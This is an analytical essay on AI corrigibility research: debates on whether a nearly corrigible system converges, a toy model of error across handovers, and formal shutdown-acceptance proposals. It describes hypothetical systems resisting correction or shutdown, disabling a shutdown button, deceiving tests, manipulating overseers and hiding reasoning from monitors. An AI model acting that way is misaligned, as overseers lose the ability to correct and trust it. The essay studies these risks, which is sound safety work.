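In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) describes a stricter proposal by the AI researcher Max Harms, called corrigibility as singular target. The system's only ultimate goal is to empower its overseers without manipulating them. Harms expects an almost corrigible system to help its makers make it fully corrigible, because it has no drive to protect itself from change.

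A second goal could undermine this. Suppose developers train a system to be equally corrigible and ethical, and it learns a slightly wrong version of ethics. It then has a reason to avoid correction, since a corrected system would no longer pursue that version. Most goals give a system a reason to resist having them changed. A system that cares 60 percent about paperclips and 40 percent about staples won't give up the staples for the sake of consistency. But a system whose only goal is corrigibility has no ethics of its own. If its overseers ask for a biological weapon, it is supposed to check that they understand the consequences and then build it.

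Some alignment researchers go further and argue that any capable system that starts close enough to what people want would converge on it. It could work out that its makers had probably made mistakes and that it should help to fix them. This has three requirements:

1. The system must be willing to change the standards by which it chooses.
2. The changes must aim at what people want, so the system has to care about this as well as understand it.
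3. Repeated changes must make overall progress without taking the system out of the basin.

The first requirement is hard to meet. If the system judges proposed new standards by its present ones, it will favour keeping what it has, whereas it would favour the change if it judged by the new ones. Neither result shows which standards are closer to what people want, so the system needs evidence about people. Caring about the result is even harder, because a system that had absorbed strong self-interest from human writing might understand the whole argument and still ignore its conclusion. The final requirement practically assumes what the argument is meant to prove, because a system that keeps making progress and never leaves the basin will obviously converge.

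### A toy model of correction

A simple calculation shows what a basin would need. Let e be the share of a system's values that differ from its overseers' values. At each handover, correction removes a fraction 0.5(1 − 2e) of the existing error, and the handover adds 0.02 of fresh error. These numbers are illustrative. A nearly faultless system has almost half its errors corrected each time, and one with an error of 0.25 has a quarter of them corrected. At 0.5, correction stops, because the system no longer cooperates. Below that point, the error after the next handover is

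e′ = e − 0.5e(1 − 2e) + 0.02 = 0.5e + e² + 0.02.

The error stays constant when correction exactly offsets the fresh error:

0.5e − e² = 0.02.

This equation has two solutions, about 0.044 and 0.456. The error settles at 0.044 if it starts anywhere below 0.456, and grows if it starts above that. A line of systems that starts at 0.40 falls to about 0.08 after ten handovers, while one that starts at 0.47 passes 0.5 at the fourth handover and reaches about 0.64 by the tenth.

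| Fresh error per handover | Error settles at | Highest starting error that recovers (just below) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.479 |
| 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.456 |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.07 | Never settles | None |

Correction can remove at most 0.0625 of error per handover, when e is 0.25. If each handover adds more fresh error than that, no basin remains, and even a line that starts with no errors eventually fails. The failure can be hard to foresee. With fresh error of 0.07 per handover, the error rises only from 0.22 at the ninth handover to 0.28 at the seventeenth, which might look like stability, but it passes 0.5 at the twenty-ninth.

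Eigen's error threshold has a similar effect, since a small rise in the error rate can turn lasting preservation into eventual loss. But length doesn't matter in the correction model. An error rate of 2 percent per detail alters about 2 percent of the values, whether they consist of a thousand details or a billion. At a σ of 10, Eigen's bound would require fewer than three errors per billion bits to maintain 800 million bits, while the correction model tolerates up to one error in 16. The correction model can tolerate more errors because it assumes that the right values exist outside the line of systems and that somebody applies them at every handover, whereas a strand of RNA has no outside reference.

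In the correction model, a line that starts with an error of 0.5 or more never recovers, however low the fresh error is. The master sequence in Eigen's model, by contrast, recovers even from extreme rarity if the error rate is below the threshold. This dependence on the starting point is closer to Eigen's paradox than to his bound, because the first system must already be good enough for correction to work, just as the first copying ribozyme had to be accurate enough to maintain itself.

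In the earlier rule for accumulating errors, each handover multiplied the existing error by a fixed number, b. Here b is 0.5 + e, so a more faulty system also passes on a larger share of its faults.

The result depends heavily on how far a system can stray before it stops accepting correction. If correction removes a fraction k of small errors, and that fraction falls linearly to zero as the error reaches s, a basin exists only while fresh error is below ks/4. With k at 0.5, reducing s from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers this limit from 0.0625 to 0.0125, so the example's fresh error of 0.02 would be too large for a basin to exist. Nobody has measured k or s for any AI system.

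The model also measures all errors on one scale, keeps the overseers' values fixed and adds the same new error at each handover. Real errors may vary more in size. A line that had settled at 0.044 would need a sudden error of more than 0.4 to leave the basin. If each handover had a one-in-1,000 chance of such an error, about 10 percent of lines would leave within 100 handovers. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes an AI model's behavior broadly, suggests that large jumps are possible.

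### Can a system help people without knowing their values?

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) argues that a powerful system can't be fully corrigible without working out human values. His example is a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, asks for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time to look at every picture, so the valet can sway him by choosing which ones go on top. A corrigible valet would bring a representative selection.

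That is straightforward only when the billionaire's wishes are clear. He may claim to care only about kindness when the valet knows that he also enjoys flattery. He may be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremember what he was like then. Or he may want to give the money to charity but have only a vague idea of what makes a charity good, so almost anything the valet teaches him will shape his values.

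A list of forbidden techniques could rule out lies and threats, but it would achieve little if a system could talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. Armstrong concludes that a test of strong corrigibility has to judge the outcome, by comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with some ideal. A system that could make this comparison would already have largely established human values, and might as well act on them directly.

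Christiano replied in the comments that the overseer could ask the system what it was trying to achieve. If it admitted that it was trying to change his beliefs in a way he didn't want, he could tell it to stop. If it hid this, further questions would force it to tell more and more elaborate lies, which would be a far clearer failure than a badly chosen photograph. Another commenter argued that steering a frugal man towards charities with low administrative costs is corrigible if the system does so because he is frugal, but not if it does so because those charities are easier for it to assess.

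Armstrong answered that a system can mislead people with true statements. The valet could truthfully say that he was helping his employer write his will.

Christiano's reply weakens the objection, because checking a system's motives requires much less than a complete account of human values. But a system could manipulate people without aiming to, for instance if training had rewarded answers that people found convincing. Checking its motives wouldn't reveal that. Armstrong himself thinks weaker forms of corrigibility are useful while people work on the larger problem. At best, he says, they would turn manipulation from something a system pursues into a random walk. That would still be a large gain over many handovers, because random changes add up much more slowly than changes in one direction.

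### What if the overseers are wrong?

The toy model measures error against the overseers' values, but a system can change those values. In the comments on Armstrong's essay, the researcher Wei Dai imagines a system that openly offers to explain some arguments in moral philosophy. The system unknowingly overrates certain kinds of argument and explains them very persuasively. The user asks questions, gets honest answers and ends up convinced of something false.

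If corrigibility means deferring to the user as he was at the start, there is no basin of attraction, because nothing pulls the system back towards beliefs he has since abandoned. There may be a basin if it means deferring to the user as he is now, but the system can move that basin by influencing him.

Christiano chose the current user. He wants AI to help people revise their values in the ways they would like, and doesn't expect it to remove all risk of moral error. He also suggested that changes such as compulsory schooling and the decline of religion may have caused more value change that people never endorsed than AI will. Wei Dai worried that small misunderstandings about how people want their values to change could snowball. Many people have no clear wishes about how their values should change, so a system's own tendencies might decide it for them. The two agreed that corrigibility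 doesn't solve these problems, but disagreed about how urgent they are.

In the toy model, suppose the overseers' values also shift by 0.01 at each handover, in different details each time. The systems would follow, staying within about 0.07 of their current overseers. After 50 handovers, however, both the overseers and the systems would disagree with the original overseers about half of their values, even though every check along the way could have given a good result.

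Wei Dai (2022) extends the worry to values that are already distorted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* People may overrate the moral ideas of their own time, avoid arguments against their beliefs or prefer advisers who agree with them. If people can be wrong about their own values, an overseer and a corrigible system may together act on a distorted version of the overseer's true values. For the pair to end up with the right values, there must be a basin of attraction around those values as well as around corrigibility. But if there is, a system that learned human values directly and got them slightly wrong could be in that basin too, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage.

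One reply was that the basin may be very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. A system could look for mistakes in its own reasoning, using its best current idea of what counts as a mistake. If it started close enough to human ways of thinking, it might remove mistakes faster than it made new ones. General principles of reasoning are easier to get right than particular moral questions, partly because people can see which principles work in practice. On this view, developers can tolerate many wrong answers about values as long as the method for reconsidering them is sound.

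In the toy model, a dimension is thin when s is small. If s were 0.5 for most values but 0.1 for a few, a fresh error of 0.02 would leave the first group stable and the second without a basin. Wei Dai doubts that people will be careful enough to avoid the thin dimensions. By his generous estimate, the equivalent of three people worked full-time on the relevant philosophical questions in connection with AI risk.

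Another commenter defended corrigibility, arguing that it leaves mistaken values open to later change, whereas a system that learns values directly may fix its best guess permanently. Wei Dai answered that overseers with bad habits of thought could make their own mistakes permanent. He added that people could at least examine what a value-learning system had learned about those habits, and might notice the danger. The commenter's defence still seems good while people remain willing to reconsider, but it fails if whatever distorted their values also made them less willing to do so.

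### Errors that nobody corrects

The ravine only illustrates the basin, and sceptics have asked whether anyone has argued that the basin exists. Training usually improves whatever developers measure, so they could keep making a system more corrigible if they could measure corrigibility. They cannot, because a corrigible system and a deceptive one can behave identically in tests. The case for the basin therefore depends on the system monitoring itself. The system has to understand corrigibility, want to stay corrigible and notice when it is changing, and further learning could damage any of these.

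For example, a corrigible system might learn how much its supervisor loves a particular friend and start to care about the friend too. It might then decide to obey every order from the supervisor except an order to hurt the friend. The supervisor may never give that order, but the system would now resist any attempt to remove the exception. Supporters of this example admit that it is invented, but most of the examples in favour of the basin are also invented.

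Defenders reply that a long list of possible failures doesn't make failure likely. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, yet most household glasses are intact because people know how to handle them. An intelligent system would likewise choose its own changes with some care, and should get better at keeping its goals stable as it becomes more capable. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that drift is inevitable. But a system would have to acquire this skill before it became dangerous, and nothing guarantees that it would.

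A system may also be very close to corrigible and still defend its one fault. A system that does whatever its supervisor wants, unless that would wipe out the frogs of the Amazon, would try to stop its supervisor from removing that exception. Yet someone might call it 99.9 percent corrigible, and with e at 0.001 the toy model would predict an easy recovery. Whether an error affects the system's willingness to accept correction can matter more than the size of the error.

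A slightly wrong target causes the same trouble. If developers aim for human flourishing but instil something that only resembles it, the system may try to understand the substitute better. It will correct mistakes about details and methods, but it has no reason to correct the target. Christiano's proposal avoids part of this problem by making the target whatever the overseer prefers. Mistakes about particular preferences then remain correctable, though a mistake about who the overseer is or what counts as a preference might not be.

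Even a small share of uncorrectable errors adds up. Suppose that 5 percent of the fresh error in the toy model, or 0.001 per handover, is never corrected and reduces the system's cooperation like any other error. After about 225 handovers, the accumulated uncorrected error would leave no basin in which the other errors could be corrected.

Gillen expects the most important flaws to go uncorrected because nobody will notice them in time. He compares developers to engineers who have to build an ocean-going cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks, but whether the ship survives a storm after ten years of wear depends on how well they understand the differences between the lake and the ocean. For an AI system, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped with many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought at length about why it does what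 it does. When developers do find a fault, the easiest remedy is to train on examples of it, which may remove the cause or may just teach the system to pass the test.

One commenter asked why there could be no middle ground, in which a system notices a problem as it develops and reports it. Gillen accepted that this could happen with gradual changes, such as a system slowly coming to know more than its overseers, but he thought many changes would be sudden, like realising that one no longer endorses a habit. The commenter pointed out that people who lose their religious faith often do so in stages, with early doubts they could mention to someone. Gillen agreed this was a decent analogy.

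His conclusion that the approach is "near guaranteed to fail" rests mainly on his own attempts to imagine flaws that would pass every test, and he acknowledges that this could exaggerate the risk. His more modest claim, that correction slows as the visible faults run out, is easier to accept. It also fits the experiments with automated researchers, whose improvements didn't generalise when they had only one benchmark.

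Gillen distinguishes these proposals from MIRI's original idea of corrigibility, which has no basin of attraction around corrigibility itself. The designers have to get one property right at the outset, the system's lasting recognition that it may be flawed, and can then improve everything else by trial and error. That property would have to survive every handover, so the length of its description matters.

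### How short could the instruction be?

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a procedure for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The paper's main example is an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target. On the way, it passes a square that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. By default, the agent heads for the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, it first detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes out of its way to trigger requests.

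Hudson's procedure first lets the agent refuse updates at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing them. (Shutdown counts as a kind of update.) It then gives the agent a new goal, which scores each action immediately and ignores later rewards. The score is the value that the action would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused all updates, plus a small bonus, δ, if the agent accepts them. With illustrative values and a δ of 0.1, the choices look like this:

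| Action | Value under the original goal | Score under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refusing any request | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accepting any request | 8 | 8.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible as long as the original goal doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. If actions also have the same consequences whatever the agent's goal, the agent performs as well as before until a request arrives. The procedure worked in simple grid worlds. Language models given the procedure as a written instruction became much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down. The conference summary of *Corrigibility Transformation*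 describes the models' task as writing code.

The procedure fits into eight lines. Even a full page of 3,000 characters would be only 24,000 bits, about 0.003 percent of the low estimate for a usable description of human values. Under Eigen's bound, with a σ of 10, selection could maintain that much information at an error rate of about one bit in 10,000. Developers could also store the page as a file.

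But those lines refer to several things they don't contain, including the original goal, an accurate prediction of each action's value and the official channels for updates. The agent would also accept a harmful update from anyone who gained control of those channels. And the procedure removes the agent's reason to resist correction but doesn't give it the desire to improve that Christiano's argument requires, so the overseers would have to do all the correcting.

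Judgement is needed again when an agent creates successors. Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The definition assumes a known set of actions that would create agents without this property. With a redesigned successor, somebody would have to work out which actions belong in that set. That still requires a value judgement, though a narrower one than usual, because the only question is whether the successor will accept correction and ensure that its own successors do.

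*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) starts from five requirements that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from asking, doesn't try to cause its own shutdown, builds only successors that respect shutdown, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Nayebi proves that no single reward can satisfy all five across a class of environments in which agents can tamper with their rewards. Nayebi instead proposes five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

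Weights enforce this order. In the most favourable case, with task rewards between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 would meet Nayebi's conditions. With these weights, the best policy in a single decision is always to wait for permission, however valuable the task. Learning the scores imperfectly weakens this guarantee, but if the agent's overall score and its planning are each off by at most 0.001, the weights still limit the chance of a violation to about 1.2 percent.

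This tolerates much more error than Yudkowsky's telephone number. But the single-decision guarantee requires the learned scores to be accurate in every possible situation, and they may be least accurate in rare ones. Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. However, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that someone has modified will ever stop being corrigible. Checks over a limited number of steps are feasible, which suits developers who can inspect each successor and renew their approval regularly.

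Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so a corrigible agent can do more harm than good and a beneficial one can resist control. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that switching the agent off does no harm on average and that a vigilant overseer does so whenever the agent's action would be worse than stopping. The overseer may need all the rich values that the agent lacks to recognise those occasions. The agent needs less information about values because the overseer supplies the rest.

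The full description of the five scores is also longer than it looks. Nayebi defines truthfulness for a finite formal language in which every sentence already has a precise meaning. For an agent that speaks English, fixing those meanings would require much of C, the detailed model of human culture. So the description is again short only if C is already given.

A short formula can also be badly wrong even when it looks reasonable. One proposal rewarded a system according to how much better things went when people's actions expressed their values than in a comparison case. The system could increase its reward by making the comparison case terrible, and that case turned out to include ordinary life. The proposal's author later withdrew the formula.

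In 2017, Christiano gave roughly even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance. He didn't think developers needed one, because he expected systems to learn corrigible reasoning from human supervision. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky would rely on corrigibility only if it were simple enough for people to formalise and check, since a system that seemed corrigible while less capable than humans might interpret the same principle very differently later. The formal work partly meets Yudkowsky's condition, with short, checkable rules for shutting down and accepting updates. It helps much less with manipulation, and there is still no short rule for how Armstrong's valet should choose the photographs.
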